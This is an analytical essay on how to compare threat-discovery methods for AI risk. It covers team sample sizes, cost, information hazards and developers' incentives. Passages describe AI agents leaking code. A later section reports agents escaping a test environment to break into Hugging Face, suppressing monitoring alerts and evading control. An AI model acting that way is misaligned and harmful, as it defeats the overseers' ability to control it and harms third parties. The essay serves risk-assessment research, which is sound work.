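Testing may not settle the matter either. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model produces a harmful output either once in 1,000 attempts or once in 2,000, and a tester sees no harm in 520 attempts. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 44 per cent, only slightly below the original 50. The same number of clean attempts shows even less when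 the harm is rarer. By Kaur's calculation, if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 clean attempts would not halve the odds of the higher rate.

These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the tester does not adapt. Kaur shows that a skilled tester can learn much more from each attempt if their approach nearly always succeeds against a dangerous model and rarely against a safe one. That could help scorers who doubt that a model can perform one step in a pathway. But they couldn't use it to learn whether a tired engineer would approve the model's request, or whether a criminal would think of making it.

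Scorers will therefore often have to judge only whether a pathway is plausible, a much weaker test that a team can pass easily by listing many plausible variations. Adamov and colleagues counted only how many known flaws two threat-modelling tools covered, and did not count false positives. They argue that threats with no corresponding flaw in the test application can still be valid, because there is "no theoretical upper limit" to the number of valid threats. That seems right, but if nearly every sensible entry is valid, nearly every team will have high precision, and if the number of valid entries is unlimited, no finite list can have meaningful recall. An agent could leak code through an email, a web form or a comment in a public file, and an analyst could divide each of these into ten more. Scorers need a rule for grouping variations and leaving out trivial ones, and the rule they choose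 will affect the results.

People also make mistakes when a correct answer exists. Mbaka and Tuma ran a pilot in which 41 master's students judged 20 security threats, 10 of which the researchers had made up. The students had four and a half hours of training and worked in four groups, with or without a system diagram and with or without advice from a language model. On average, the groups accepted between 3.1 and 7.4 of the 10 bogus threats as real. In the worst group, which had both the diagram and the language model, almost half of the threats that students accepted were bogus. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now badly out of date, so this result is weak evidence about the value of current AI advice. But even the students with no diagram or model accepted about three bogus threats each. Experienced scorers would presumably do better, but their task would also be harder because there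 is no answer key for severe AI harms.

One of the bogus threats describes an attacker with no privileges who submits code to a GitHub repository. The researchers call it bogus because GitHub lets owners set protection rules that prevent this. But the owner has to set those rules, so the threat could be real for one repository and bogus for another. If a brief leaves out such a setting, two careful scorers can disagree about whether a pathway is real without either being wrong.

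### A total that changes during the study

Hospitals and factories change too. Shebl and colleagues warn that an analysis of hospital care is valid only for a limited time, because new guidelines and technologies keep changing how care is given. AI changes much faster. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems become significantly more capable from month to month. Mylius cites an STPA at Google that took five months. A new AI model could arrive before an analysis that long was finished.

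The set of real pathways can also change without a new model. Ziosi and colleagues note that what an AI system can do also depends on how people prompt it, which tools it can use and which other systems it connects to. If a company gives its research agent access to email halfway through a study, every pathway that runs through email becomes possible. Users may also discover a new way to prompt the same model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that advanced AI can make new attack strategies possible, so an outsider's options may grow even if the company changes nothing.

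This can make a comparison unfair if the teams work at different times. A workshop held in March might dismiss a pathway because the agent is not capable enough, while STPA analysts who finish in August might include it because a newer model is capable enough. Both teams would be right, but scorers would record a miss for the workshop if they used an August list, or a false alarm for STPA if they used a March list.

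Organisers can deal with this by fixing the model version, tools and permissions in the brief and scoring every entry against that description. The comparison is then fair, although the recall figures may apply to a system the company has already replaced. The ranking of the methods could remain useful for longer, but only if the method that did better on the old system also does better on the new one, which a single study can't establish.

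## How many teams would a comparison need, and what would they cost?

A comparison needs several teams for each method, because the pathways on a team's list all reflect that team's strengths and blind spots. With only one team per method, giving both teams a bigger system with more pathways to find won't show whether a difference in results comes from the method or the people.

### One team per method

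A study at two automotive companies had this problem. *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that some of them had developed. In STRIDE, analysts draw a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system, then look for threats to each element and rank the threats by risk at the end. In eSTRIDE, they first decide which assets matter most, then concentrate on the parts of the diagram that handle those assets.

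Each company chose one of its own systems and provided two teams, one for each method. The first company's system updates the control software in trucks, and that company's teams had experience with threat analysis. The second company's system tests components for self-driving cars, and that company's teams knew the system well but had little background in security. Fifteen people took part, including two students who only observed.

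| Company | Method | Correct threats | High-priority threats | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | STRIDE | 12 | 4 | 3 h 50 min |
| First | eSTRIDE | 13 | 8 | 5 h 10 min |
| Second | STRIDE | 40 | 6 | 7 h |
| Second | eSTRIDE | 32 | 15 | 5 h 45 min |

The methods produced similar numbers of correct threats, but the eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority ones. At the second company, 15 of the eSTRIDE team's 32 threats were high-priority, compared with 6 of the STRIDE team's 40. Each set of threats came from a single team, so the threats are not independent observations. A standard chi-squared test that treats them as independent gives a p-value of about 0.003, which would mean that a gap this large would appear only about three times in 1,000 if the methods were equally good at finding important threats.

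But the test assumes that the 72 threats are independent, as if 72 people had each contributed one, when they came from two teams. If the methods were equally good, one team at each company would probably still have found more high-priority threats than the other. The chance that the eSTRIDE team would find more both times is one in four.

At the first company, the eSTRIDE team also had an extra member and took 80 minutes longer. The study's first author, who had helped develop eSTRIDE, decided which threats were correct, although she consulted the companies' experts when she was unsure. The teams' lists overlapped little. At the second company, the teams found 58 different correct threats between them, but only 14 were on both lists. Two teams using the same method might have overlapped just as little, but no company had two such teams.

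In an earlier paper of the same name, which covers only the first company, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) explain that they chose realism over a larger sample. They also acknowledge that differences in how the teams worked might come from team dynamics instead of the techniques. The small sample was reasonable for a study of how analysts work, since the researchers could transcribe and examine nine hours of recordings, but it is poorly suited to finding out which method has higher recall.

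### Two experiments with students

Students are much easier to recruit in large numbers. *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (Tuma, 2021) reports an experiment on two versions of STRIDE, run over two academic years with 110 master's students. In the per-element version, analysts examine each part of the diagram separately, while in the per-interaction version they examine pairs of parts that exchange data, such as a sensor sending readings to a gateway.

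The researchers assigned the students at random to 27 teams of about four people. Fourteen teams used the per-element version and 13 used the per-interaction version. After four hours of training, all the teams analysed the same home monitoring system in a supervised four-hour session. The students already knew the system from their course.

Average recall was 62 per cent for the per-element teams and 49 per cent for the per-interaction teams, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). Average precision was 60 per cent for both. The per-element teams also found slightly more correct threats per hour, but that difference was not significant.

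The experiment shows that a controlled comparison of recall is possible, but the 13-point difference is fairly fragile. Tuma tested three main outcomes, and each extra test adds another chance of a fluke. The simplest correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by three, and the recall result would not meet the new threshold of 0.017.

Scoring is another weakness. Each team drew its own diagram, so Tuma built a separate reference list of threats for each diagram and then assessed the reports herself. She doesn't mention hiding which version a team had used, and a lack of blind scoring could explain the result. The lists averaged about 23 threats for both groups, so a difference in their length can't explain it.

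The cause of the difference is also unclear. Tuma suggests that the per-element teams may have benefited from drawing smaller diagrams, or from documentation that was easier to use and had more examples. If the documentation was responsible, a better manual for the per-interaction version could remove the gap.

Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with 45 master's students and the same home monitoring system. The students formed 12 per-element teams and 10 per-interaction teams, nearly all pairs, and had about two hours instead of four. The researchers merged the earlier reference lists into one but did not count the threats each team missed. The replication therefore has no recall figure and can't confirm or refute the original experiment's only significant main result.

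It does report how much precision varied between teams. The per-element teams averaged 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 26 points, and the per-interaction teams averaged 43 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28. (The standard deviation measures how far teams typically fall from their group's average.) Two teams had no correct threats, while the most precise team scored 87 per cent. Another team reported 70 threats, of which seven were correct. With this much variation, a comparison of 22 teams could reliably detect only a difference of about 32 points or more.

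The three-point difference was not significant, but that doesn't show that the two versions are equally precise. Mbaka and Tuma tested for this separately, counting the versions as equivalent if their precision differed by less than five points. When the test did not establish equivalence, they concluded that the versions were not equivalent, but the experiment was too small to tell. Even if the two versions were identical, it would take roughly 500 teams per version to have an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence within five points.

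### How much does recall vary between teams?

Tuma reported no standard deviation for recall in the original experiment. Working backwards from the p-value, as though it came from a test that compares averages, gives a standard deviation of about 15 points. This estimate is rough because the actual test was based on ranks.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, an earlier study by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, measured the spread directly by having ten teams of students apply STRIDE to an online newspaper publishing system. The 41 students were in the last year of a master's degree and chose their own teams. Two security experts independently scored the reports against the entries in STRIDE's threat catalogue that applied to the system, usually about 60 per team. They disagreed on fewer than 4 per cent of the threats they reviewed.

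Average recall was 36 per cent, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The weakest team found 13 per cent of the threats and the best found 96 per cent. Without the best team, the standard deviation falls to about 14 points, close to the estimate from Tuma's experiment, but there is no obvious reason to exclude that team. A comparison of methods for AI could also include one exceptional team, which would make whichever method it used look much better.

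A longer list of threats would do little to reduce this variation. If every team had the same chance of finding each threat, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six percentage points on a list of 60. Most of the spread must therefore have other causes, probably differences in ability, effort or how the teams worked together.

### What can students tell us?

Random assignment makes a comparison between groups of students fair, even if they are all beginners. Tuma's result is therefore some evidence that beginners find more threats with the per-element version. About four-fifths of the students in the experiment rated their own security expertise as limited or very insufficient, so the result is much weaker evidence about experts. Mbaka and Tuma note that STRIDE's documentation presents the per-interaction version as more suitable for experts, so the ranking could reverse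 with more experienced teams.

Scandariato and colleagues cite studies in which students performed about as well as professionals, but those studies tested tasks such as selecting requirements and estimating how long work would take. Finding a pathway from an AI system to a biological attack depends much more on specialist knowledge. A student team might miss it with any method, which would make two methods look similar even if experts would get different results with them.

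Student experiments can still help in planning a comparison by showing whether the instructions are clear, whether scorers agree, and roughly how much teams' results vary. Specialists might vary less than students because they share more training, or more because each knows a different field. Professional teams in other fields often differ widely, so specialists may too.

### Working out the number of teams

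The number of teams depends on the spread and on the smallest difference that the organisers want to detect. A common standard is to accept a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and to require an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. The second figure is called the power of the study. For two equal groups, the usual approximation is:

Teams per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

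The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Suppose team recall has a standard deviation of 15 points, an assumption that Tuma's result roughly supports. To detect a 10-point difference, the organisers would need 2 × 7.84 × 2.25, or about 36 teams per method. With the 25 points that Scandariato and colleagues measured, the organisers would need many more teams.

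| Standard deviation of team recall | Teams per method for a 10-point difference | Teams per method for a 20-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points (assumed) | 36 | 9 |
| 25 points (measured with ten student teams) | 98 | 25 |

A correction for small samples adds about one team per method. Halving the difference to be detected, from 20 points to 10, roughly quadruples the number of teams, so few other design choices matter as much.

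By this standard, Tuma's experiment was slightly too small for the effect it found. With a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment with 27 teams would have about a 60 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points, so a repeat of the same size could easily miss a real effect.

For AI, it seems sensible to look for a 20-point difference first. The two versions of STRIDE are very similar, yet their average recall differed by 13 points. An open workshop and STPA are much less alike, so they may well differ by more, although nobody has measured this. A study with nine teams per method could miss a 10-point difference, so a null result would not prove that the methods are equally good.

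Organisers could also try to reduce the spread. In *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, Tuma and Mbaka (2022) propose further student experiments in which everyone receives the same data flow diagram. This would allow a single reference list and make the results much easier to compare. But drawing the diagram is part of the method. An STPA team given a finished control structure, for example, could not leave out an important controller, so the comparison would not reveal one of the ways STPA can fail.

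### Using each team twice

A crossover design, in which every team uses both methods, also reduces the number of teams needed. A team might hold a workshop on one AI system and later apply STPA to another. The organisers then compare each team's results with the two methods, so a strong team no longer gives one method an advantage.

With a standard deviation of 15 points and a target difference of 10, the parallel-team design needs 72 teams in total. A crossover needs about 36 even if a team's recall with one method is uncorrelated with its recall with the other, because each team provides two results. It needs about 18 if the correlation is 0.5. Those 18 teams would still carry out 36 analyses, so the crossover saves more on recruitment than on working time.

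Teams that use both methods can't forget the first when they start the second. Analysts who have just spent weeks using STPA to ask how each control action could become unsafe will probably keep asking that in a workshop. Ideas that came from STPA would then be counted as the workshop's results. Using a different system the second time prevents teams from copying pathways from their first list, but it doesn't stop them from asking STPA's question.

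Organisers normally have half the teams start with each method and vary which system they analyse first. This balances out the effects of practice and fatigue, but not of lessons that carry over more strongly in one direction. Doing STPA first probably affects a later workshop more than a workshop affects a later STPA, which would make the two methods look more alike than they are. The organisers could ignore the second round and compare only the teams' first analyses. But with 18 teams, that leaves nine per method, which is enough to detect a difference of 20 points but not 10.

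### From teams to expert days

The cost of a team depends mainly on how long its analysis takes. The student teams that Scandariato and colleagues studied spent an average of 25 hours per team, or about three working days. In a later year, four teams analysed the system after adding security controls to it, and the average rose to 74 hours.

A study by RAND, an American research institute, is a better guide to expert work on severe AI risks. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three played attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks, or a maximum of 240 hours (30 working days) per team.

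STPA can take even longer. If the two engineers in the Google pilot that Mylius describes worked half-time for five months, their analysis took about 100 person-days. Because the teams need equal time, the team using the faster method would have to be paid for as many days as the team using the slower one.

| Model for the exercise | Expert days per team | 18 teams | 72 teams | 196 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
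| Student STRIDE analysis | 3 | 54 | 216 | 588 |
| RAND exercise | 30 | 540 | 2,160 | 5,880 |
| Google STPA pilot (assuming half-time work) | 100 | 1,800 | 7,200 | 19,600 |

The three totals are for a 20-point difference with the assumed spread, a 10-point difference with the same spread, and a 10-point difference with the larger measured spread. At an illustrative rate of $1,000 a day, 18 teams on the RAND model would cost $540,000 and 72 teams about $2.2 million. Replacing people with language models would be far cheaper, but the results might not apply to human teams.

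These totals leave out training and scoring. If 72 teams each listed 40 pathways, there would be 2,880 entries to score. Two scorers who each spent ten minutes on every entry would need a combined 960 hours, or another 120 expert days, before they discussed any disagreements.

Recruiting enough specialists may be harder than funding the comparison. With three members each, 72 teams would need 216 specialists, not counting the scorers. RAND's exercise involved only about a dozen teams. Anthropic reported in *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* (2023) that it spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months, which is well below the 240-hour maximum for one RAND team. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months on it, but they count as a single team.

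Adding these exercises together would not produce a usable sample, because they dealt with different systems and gave people different amounts of information. In the biological exercises, the organisers also chose the type of harm in advance and mostly wanted to know whether a model would help someone cause it. That helps assess the model, but it doesn't show which method would have identified the danger. The STPA pilots that Mylius recommends could contribute to a comparison if several companies used the same brief and ran a second method alongside STPA.

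### Is cost a good enough explanation?

Large trials on AI risk do get funded. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial with 153 participants. A trial like this needs laboratory space, materials and supervisors as well as people's time. Apart from people's time, a comparison of threat-discovery methods needs little more than meeting rooms and documents.

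In teams of four, 153 people would make 38 teams, or 19 per method. That would be enough to detect a difference of about 14 points if the standard deviation is 15, or about 23 points if it is 25. So a comparison with as many participants as this trial could produce a useful answer, unless the methods are very similar.

The study by Hong and colleagues is a weaker precedent for recruiting experts, because it tested how AI affects novices, who are easier to recruit. But OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students for *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*, a 2024 study of whether GPT-4 helps people with tasks involved in creating biological threats. Fifty specialists could form 16 teams of three, almost enough for a first comparison. A brief about an AI agent that leaks code would also be easier to staff than one about biology, because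 many more people understand software security.

More likely, funders see a clearer use for the other trials. If a trial shows that AI makes a novice much better at dangerous laboratory work, a developer can add safeguards or delay a release. Learning that STPA's recall is 20 points higher than a workshop's would only change how the developer looks for its next set of dangers. This preference may be a mistake, since a pathway has to be identified before anyone can test it in a trial, but the benefit of comparing discovery methods is less immediate and no single organisation gets all of it.

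Cost is a good reason to start with fewer than 72 expert teams, but a much weaker reason to run no comparison at all. Google's pilot used about as much staff time as three teams on the RAND model, on the half-time assumption. Six organisations that each made a similar commitment could supply the 18 teams for a first comparison.

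## How does secrecy about hazardous findings get in the way?

A company that could afford a comparison would still have to decide who may read the results. If a team does a good job of listing how an AI system could help someone carry out a biological attack, its list is at least an outline of how to carry out the attack. The scorers have to read every entry on every list, and the organisers will want scorers from outside the company to keep the scoring independent.

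*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea that a capable person can develop. Bostrom adds that drawing attention to a potent idea can be risky even if the idea is already public. Attackers have many ways to do harm and must search for the best ones, so a defender's list of the worst vulnerabilities saves them much of the work.

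Threat-discovery methods search for the same things an attacker would, so a better method produces a more dangerous list, and the pooled findings of several teams are more dangerous still. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that many attacks require several pieces of information, and that the hardest pieces to discover are the most hazardous. One team might work out how to get into a company's network and another how to avoid its monitoring, and only the organisers and scorers would see both.

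Removing the dangerous details before scoring would make matching entries much harder. If two entries describe an attacker getting past a safeguard that the organisers have blacked out, scorers can't tell whether the pathway is the same. Redaction would also affect some methods more than others. A workshop entry such as "staff fail to stop the agent in time" reveals little, but an STPA entry explains which command fails and why, which could help an attacker as well as an engineer. After redaction, the STPA entry might be no more informative than the workshop entry.

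### Dangerous, commercial and classified information

A pathway can be secret because it is dangerous, commercially sensitive or classified, though people often talk about secrecy in AI safety as a single problem.

A pathway's danger depends on who might use it. Lewis and colleagues note that the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it but harmless if a terrorist has it and lacks the means to use it. A confidentiality agreement doesn't remove the danger, because each additional reader could leak the information.

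Commercial information is easier to handle because an academic with no ties to a competitor could usually read it under a confidentiality agreement. For example, the control structure for an STPA might show how a company supervises its AI agents, which would interest a competitor but be of little use to a terrorist. Bostrom treats the loss of intellectual property to a rival firm as a separate hazard from information that strengthens an enemy.

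Classification is a legal status, so even a trustworthy expert can't read classified material without a security clearance. But much dangerous information is not classified. Lewis and colleagues explain that many countries presume scientific research should be unrestricted, and use classification or export control for the exceptions. Critics consider both poorly suited to biology. Researchers often have to decide for themselves what to withhold.

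Organisations could help by saying which reason applied. SB 53, a California law on developers of the most advanced AI models, partly requires this. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), developers may redact their public disclosures only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and they must describe and justify what they remove. If the organisers of a comparison attached a similar note to each withheld entry, other researchers would know whether they needed a confidentiality agreement or a clearance to read it.

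Current reports don't always make clear what kind of information has been withheld. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing Risk Reports on its models, with redactions to protect details such as its training methods and the organisations it works with. Those examples sound more commercially sensitive than dangerous. But the contents page of Anthropic's first Risk Report lists one appendix only as "redacted", so a reader can't tell from that page what kind of information the appendix contains.

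### What developers publish and share

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information from biological evaluations into three tiers. The guidelines don't cover comparisons of threat-discovery methods, but it is fairly easy to see where their results would fit.

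| Tier | Examples from the guidelines | Likely equivalent in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question, outline of methods, participants' backgrounds, headline findings | Number of teams, scoring rules, recall and precision |
| Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and analysis | Most of the teams' lists |
| Private | Exploitable flaws in specific models, private datasets | Pathways that depend on a flaw nobody has fixed |

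Trusted networks can include government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. The Forum recommends keeping full threat models mostly private even within these networks if the potential harm is very great, so the fewest people would see the most harmful pathways.

The Forum also allows developers to withhold headline findings if they confirm a specific new threat. This is sensible when evaluating a model, but it could bias the published evidence about methods. A comparison would be more likely to stay private if one method uncovered an alarming new pathway than if neither found much, so the missing results would tend to be those showing the largest benefit.

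Reporting standards offer a partial answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting how an AI model performed on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. One criterion calls for a sample question and answer. The paper's example blacks out the pathogen, the genetic target and the laboratory steps, but gives the length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test. Developers can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if an independent party, such as a government AI institute, sees the details and vouches for them in the report.

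A redacted sample works well for a benchmark because readers mainly need to know what sort of question the model faced. Readers of a comparison would want to check whether two entries matched, which they can't do from a redacted sample. McCaslin and colleagues also limit the standard to benchmarks and say it is not sufficient for red-team exercises.

Developers share more with one another than with the public. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities in AI models, threats to those models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards).

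The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the agreement permits shared information to be used for safety research, so it could support a comparison. But its scope is narrow, and a pathway that depends on a slow shutdown decision or an overworked security team doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. Members can also share one useful discovery without the rest of the list it came from, but measuring recall against a pool requires complete lists and a record of which method produced each entry.

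### Scorers with permission to read everything

An organiser could recruit a panel of vetted scorers, with security clearances if the material is classified. The panel could be small, since one scorer spending ten minutes on each pathway could score 40 pathways from each of 18 teams in 15 working days. Only the panel and the organisers would need to see all the lists.

Developers already give some outsiders this kind of access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. For the review, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The review tries to indicate where its conclusions draw on nonpublic evidence. Several developers also share details of their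 evaluations with national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025). An institute with cleared staff would be well suited to host a scoring panel.

The main drawback is that few people have both the expertise to score the findings and permission to see them. Those who do may have trained together and worry about the same scenarios, so they could dismiss an unfamiliar pathway that a wider panel would accept. They may also know members of the teams. Governments normally grant clearances only to their own citizens, which would exclude many specialists at international AI companies. If the brief is also classified, every team member needs a clearance too, so eighteen teams of three would require 54 cleared specialists in addition to the scorers.

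Bias can also enter if the company whose method is being tested chooses the scorers. Anthropic has dealt with a similar problem by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, the power to approve the external reviewers of its Risk Reports.

Being allowed to read a pathway doesn't make it much easier to judge whether it is real. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns against turning a weakness found on a computer into a biological hazard, and recommends leaving such work to threat-assessment professionals within a security classification framework. Most panels would therefore have to judge biological pathways without testing them in a lab.

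### Combining lists from different companies

Companies that won't show each other their lists could give them to a trusted third party for matching. The third party would need to release only the length of each list and the number of pathways in common. These figures are enough for a capture-recapture estimate, and they don't reveal any pathway.

It would be safer if nobody had to read the lists. Two companies can check whether they hold the same computer file by comparing a short code calculated from each copy, but this doesn't work for pathways, because the same pathway described in slightly different words produces a completely different code. A language model on an isolated computer might be able to do the matching, but people would still need access to the lists to check a sample of its decisions.

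The third party would also hold a more dangerous document than either company had. That risk may be acceptable for pathways to leaked code, but it is much harder to justify for biological weapons if the only benefit is a better estimate of recall.

### Publishing scores without pathways

Organisers could withhold the lists but publish each team's recall and precision, the number of teams and how often the scorers agreed. This would give companies most of what they need to choose a method. But readers would have to trust the matching, because they couldn't tell from a single score how much it depended on whether the matching rule was strict or lenient. Publishing results under both kinds of rule would help, as would having a second vetted panel rescore the lists.

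A dispute over botulinum toxin shows why a second check matters. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of the toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence to avoid helping anyone make it. This restricted the number of groups that could study the toxin and made the risk harder to assess. Lewis and colleagues report that, when other laboratories received strains of the organism that produced the toxin, their results contradicted the earlier findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. A few outsiders could likewise check a comparison's scoring without the lists being published.

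Scores can also reveal more than organisers intend. Readers would learn more if organisers broke recall down by type of harm, but a table showing that nearly every team found a serious pathway through one weakness would direct attackers to it. Conspicuous secrecy is also risky because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

Organisers should agree on what they will publish before the teams start. In 2011 a Dutch virologist told a conference about his work on making H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. A US advisory board recommended against publishing his paper and a similar one only later, when both were awaiting publication. The dispute led to meetings between governments and a moratorium on such research. Lewis and colleagues argue that secrecy at such a late stage can backfire, because a public argument over whether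 to release information draws attention to it.

### Using a brief more than once

A brief is hard to reuse once people know which pathways other teams found. A later team might remember the answers, and if the lists are online, a language model helping the team may have been trained on them. Secrecy keeps the brief reusable, but it also stops other researchers from checking the results, and it becomes less reliable as participants change jobs and talk to colleagues.

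A sealed record would reduce the conflict. Before scoring begins, the organisers would lodge the teams' original lists, any reference list and the matching rule with an independent party. McCaslin and colleagues give a similar example for benchmarks, in which an evaluator registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. The organisers of a comparison could publish a code calculated from the sealed file. The code would reveal nothing about the pathways, but anyone who later gained access to the file could use the code to confirm that the file is unchanged.

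This prevents organisers from altering the answers to favour a method, but it can't fix an incomplete reference list or show that its entries are real. Organisers also have to keep the record long enough for it to be useful. They could keep it for at least five years, as large developers must do with unredacted versions of their redacted disclosures, according to LexBlog, a legal news site.

Some records could eventually become public. The Forum suggests that developers might share a model's vulnerabilities more widely once they have fixed them, or after a set time such as 12 months. But a biological pathway may never become safe to publish, because there may be no equivalent of a software patch. Lewis and colleagues warn that such information can become more hazardous as the necessary techniques get cheaper.

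### A less dangerous brief

Organisers could avoid most of these problems by choosing a subject whose pathways are safe to publish. For a cyber exercise, they could invent a company and give it old software whose flaws are already public. For biology, McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical test on troubleshooting virology experiments. It doesn't specifically include pathogens used as weapons, but its evaluators still consider it informative about the skills an attacker would need.

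The method that does best on the harmless brief might not do best on the dangerous one. The harmless subject might require less specialist knowledge, or its pathways might be so familiar that every method finds them. Organisers could check this by running the same methods on both briefs and having a vetted panel score the dangerous one. If the rankings agreed, they would have some reason to rely on the harmless brief in future, although a single agreement could be luck. They would still need someone to screen the lists before publication because, according to Lewis and colleagues, there is no clear line in biology between harmless information and information that could help an attacker.

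### Which comparisons could still go ahead?

For most subjects, secrecy restricts publication and outside checking more than it restricts the comparison itself. A company could run a comparison using only its own staff and use the result without telling anyone. Researchers in chemical safety compared teams' analyses of an ammonia plant while keeping the plant anonymous and the working reports unpublished.

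Biology is the main exception. If only cleared specialists can take part, there may be too few to form even nine teams per method, and companies may reasonably refuse to create a pooled list of ways to cause mass casualties. Secrecy could then prevent a useful comparison, unless a safer brief is a good substitute.

Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for not comparing methods on AI agents that might leak their developer's code. Mylius has already published pathways for such agents, as have Carlucci and colleagues, so the subject is evidently not too dangerous to discuss in public. A company might not want outsiders to see how it supervises its agents, but the brief could describe an invented company just as well.

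## What does a developer stand to lose by testing its own method?

A developer can avoid most of the problems with secrecy by comparing methods in private, on an invented company. It still risks learning that its own method is poor, which could be a reason not to run the test. The argument that this risk could deter developers has six steps, some with much better evidence than others.

| Step in the argument | Documented or inferred? |
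|---|---|
| A comparison can show that the developer's method missed pathways | Follows from the design |
| That finding can delay a release | Documented for safety reviews in general, inferred for a comparison |
| It can weaken a safety case | Inferred, though outside reviewers have faulted a developer's published argument |
| It can become evidence in court | Documented for reports on incidents and research, inferred for a comparison |
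| It can help rivals that tested nothing | Inferred |
| Most of the benefit goes to others | Inferred, and probably untrue for some harms |

No developer seems to have said publicly that it decided against a comparison for any of these reasons. They give a company an incentive to avoid comparisons, but it may not act on that incentive.

### Delays and safety cases

Suppose a company's workshop lists 20 real pathways, and an STPA of the same system adds 15 more. Staff would then have to work out whether any of the 15 could happen with the model they are about to release, and perhaps write new tests or add safeguards. That work could easily delay the release.

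Safety reviews have delayed releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy site that follows OpenAI's governance, quotes Zico Kolter of the company's safety committee as saying that the committee formally requested a delay twice. Its requests for more information also held up models at other times. Kolter said there had been no pushback. The site notes that details of when and why these delays happened are lacking, so we know that a safety concern can delay a release, but we don't know whether a missed threat pathway has ever done so.

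Testing its own method could weaken a developer's safety case, which usually assumes that the developer has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote Anthropic's commitment to make a compelling case that it had "mapped the most likely and consequential threat models". That case would be much harder to make if a second method had just found a serious pathway missing from the company's own list.

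Outside reviewers can already do similar damage without a comparison. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR mostly criticized the analysis, such as the small sample in a survey of how people used the model. But it also thought the argument overlooked a scenario in which AI research speeds up substantially, and that omission is close to a missed pathway.

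### Evidence in court

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cited OpenAI's own publications. In one, the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and in another it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

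Bonta could use a comparison of threat-discovery methods in the same way, especially if a company had learned of a missed pathway and released the model anyway. No one seems to have used one this way.

A developer worried about lawsuits gains only limited protection by keeping a comparison private, and more by not running one. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta had also served the company with a subpoena in September, and a subpoena can require a company to hand over documents it never meant to publish.

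A company that had compared methods, switched to the better one and blocked the pathways it found could also use the record in its legal defense, to show that it had taken care. Lawyers might still advise against the test because they can't know the result in advance.

### Who gains from the result?

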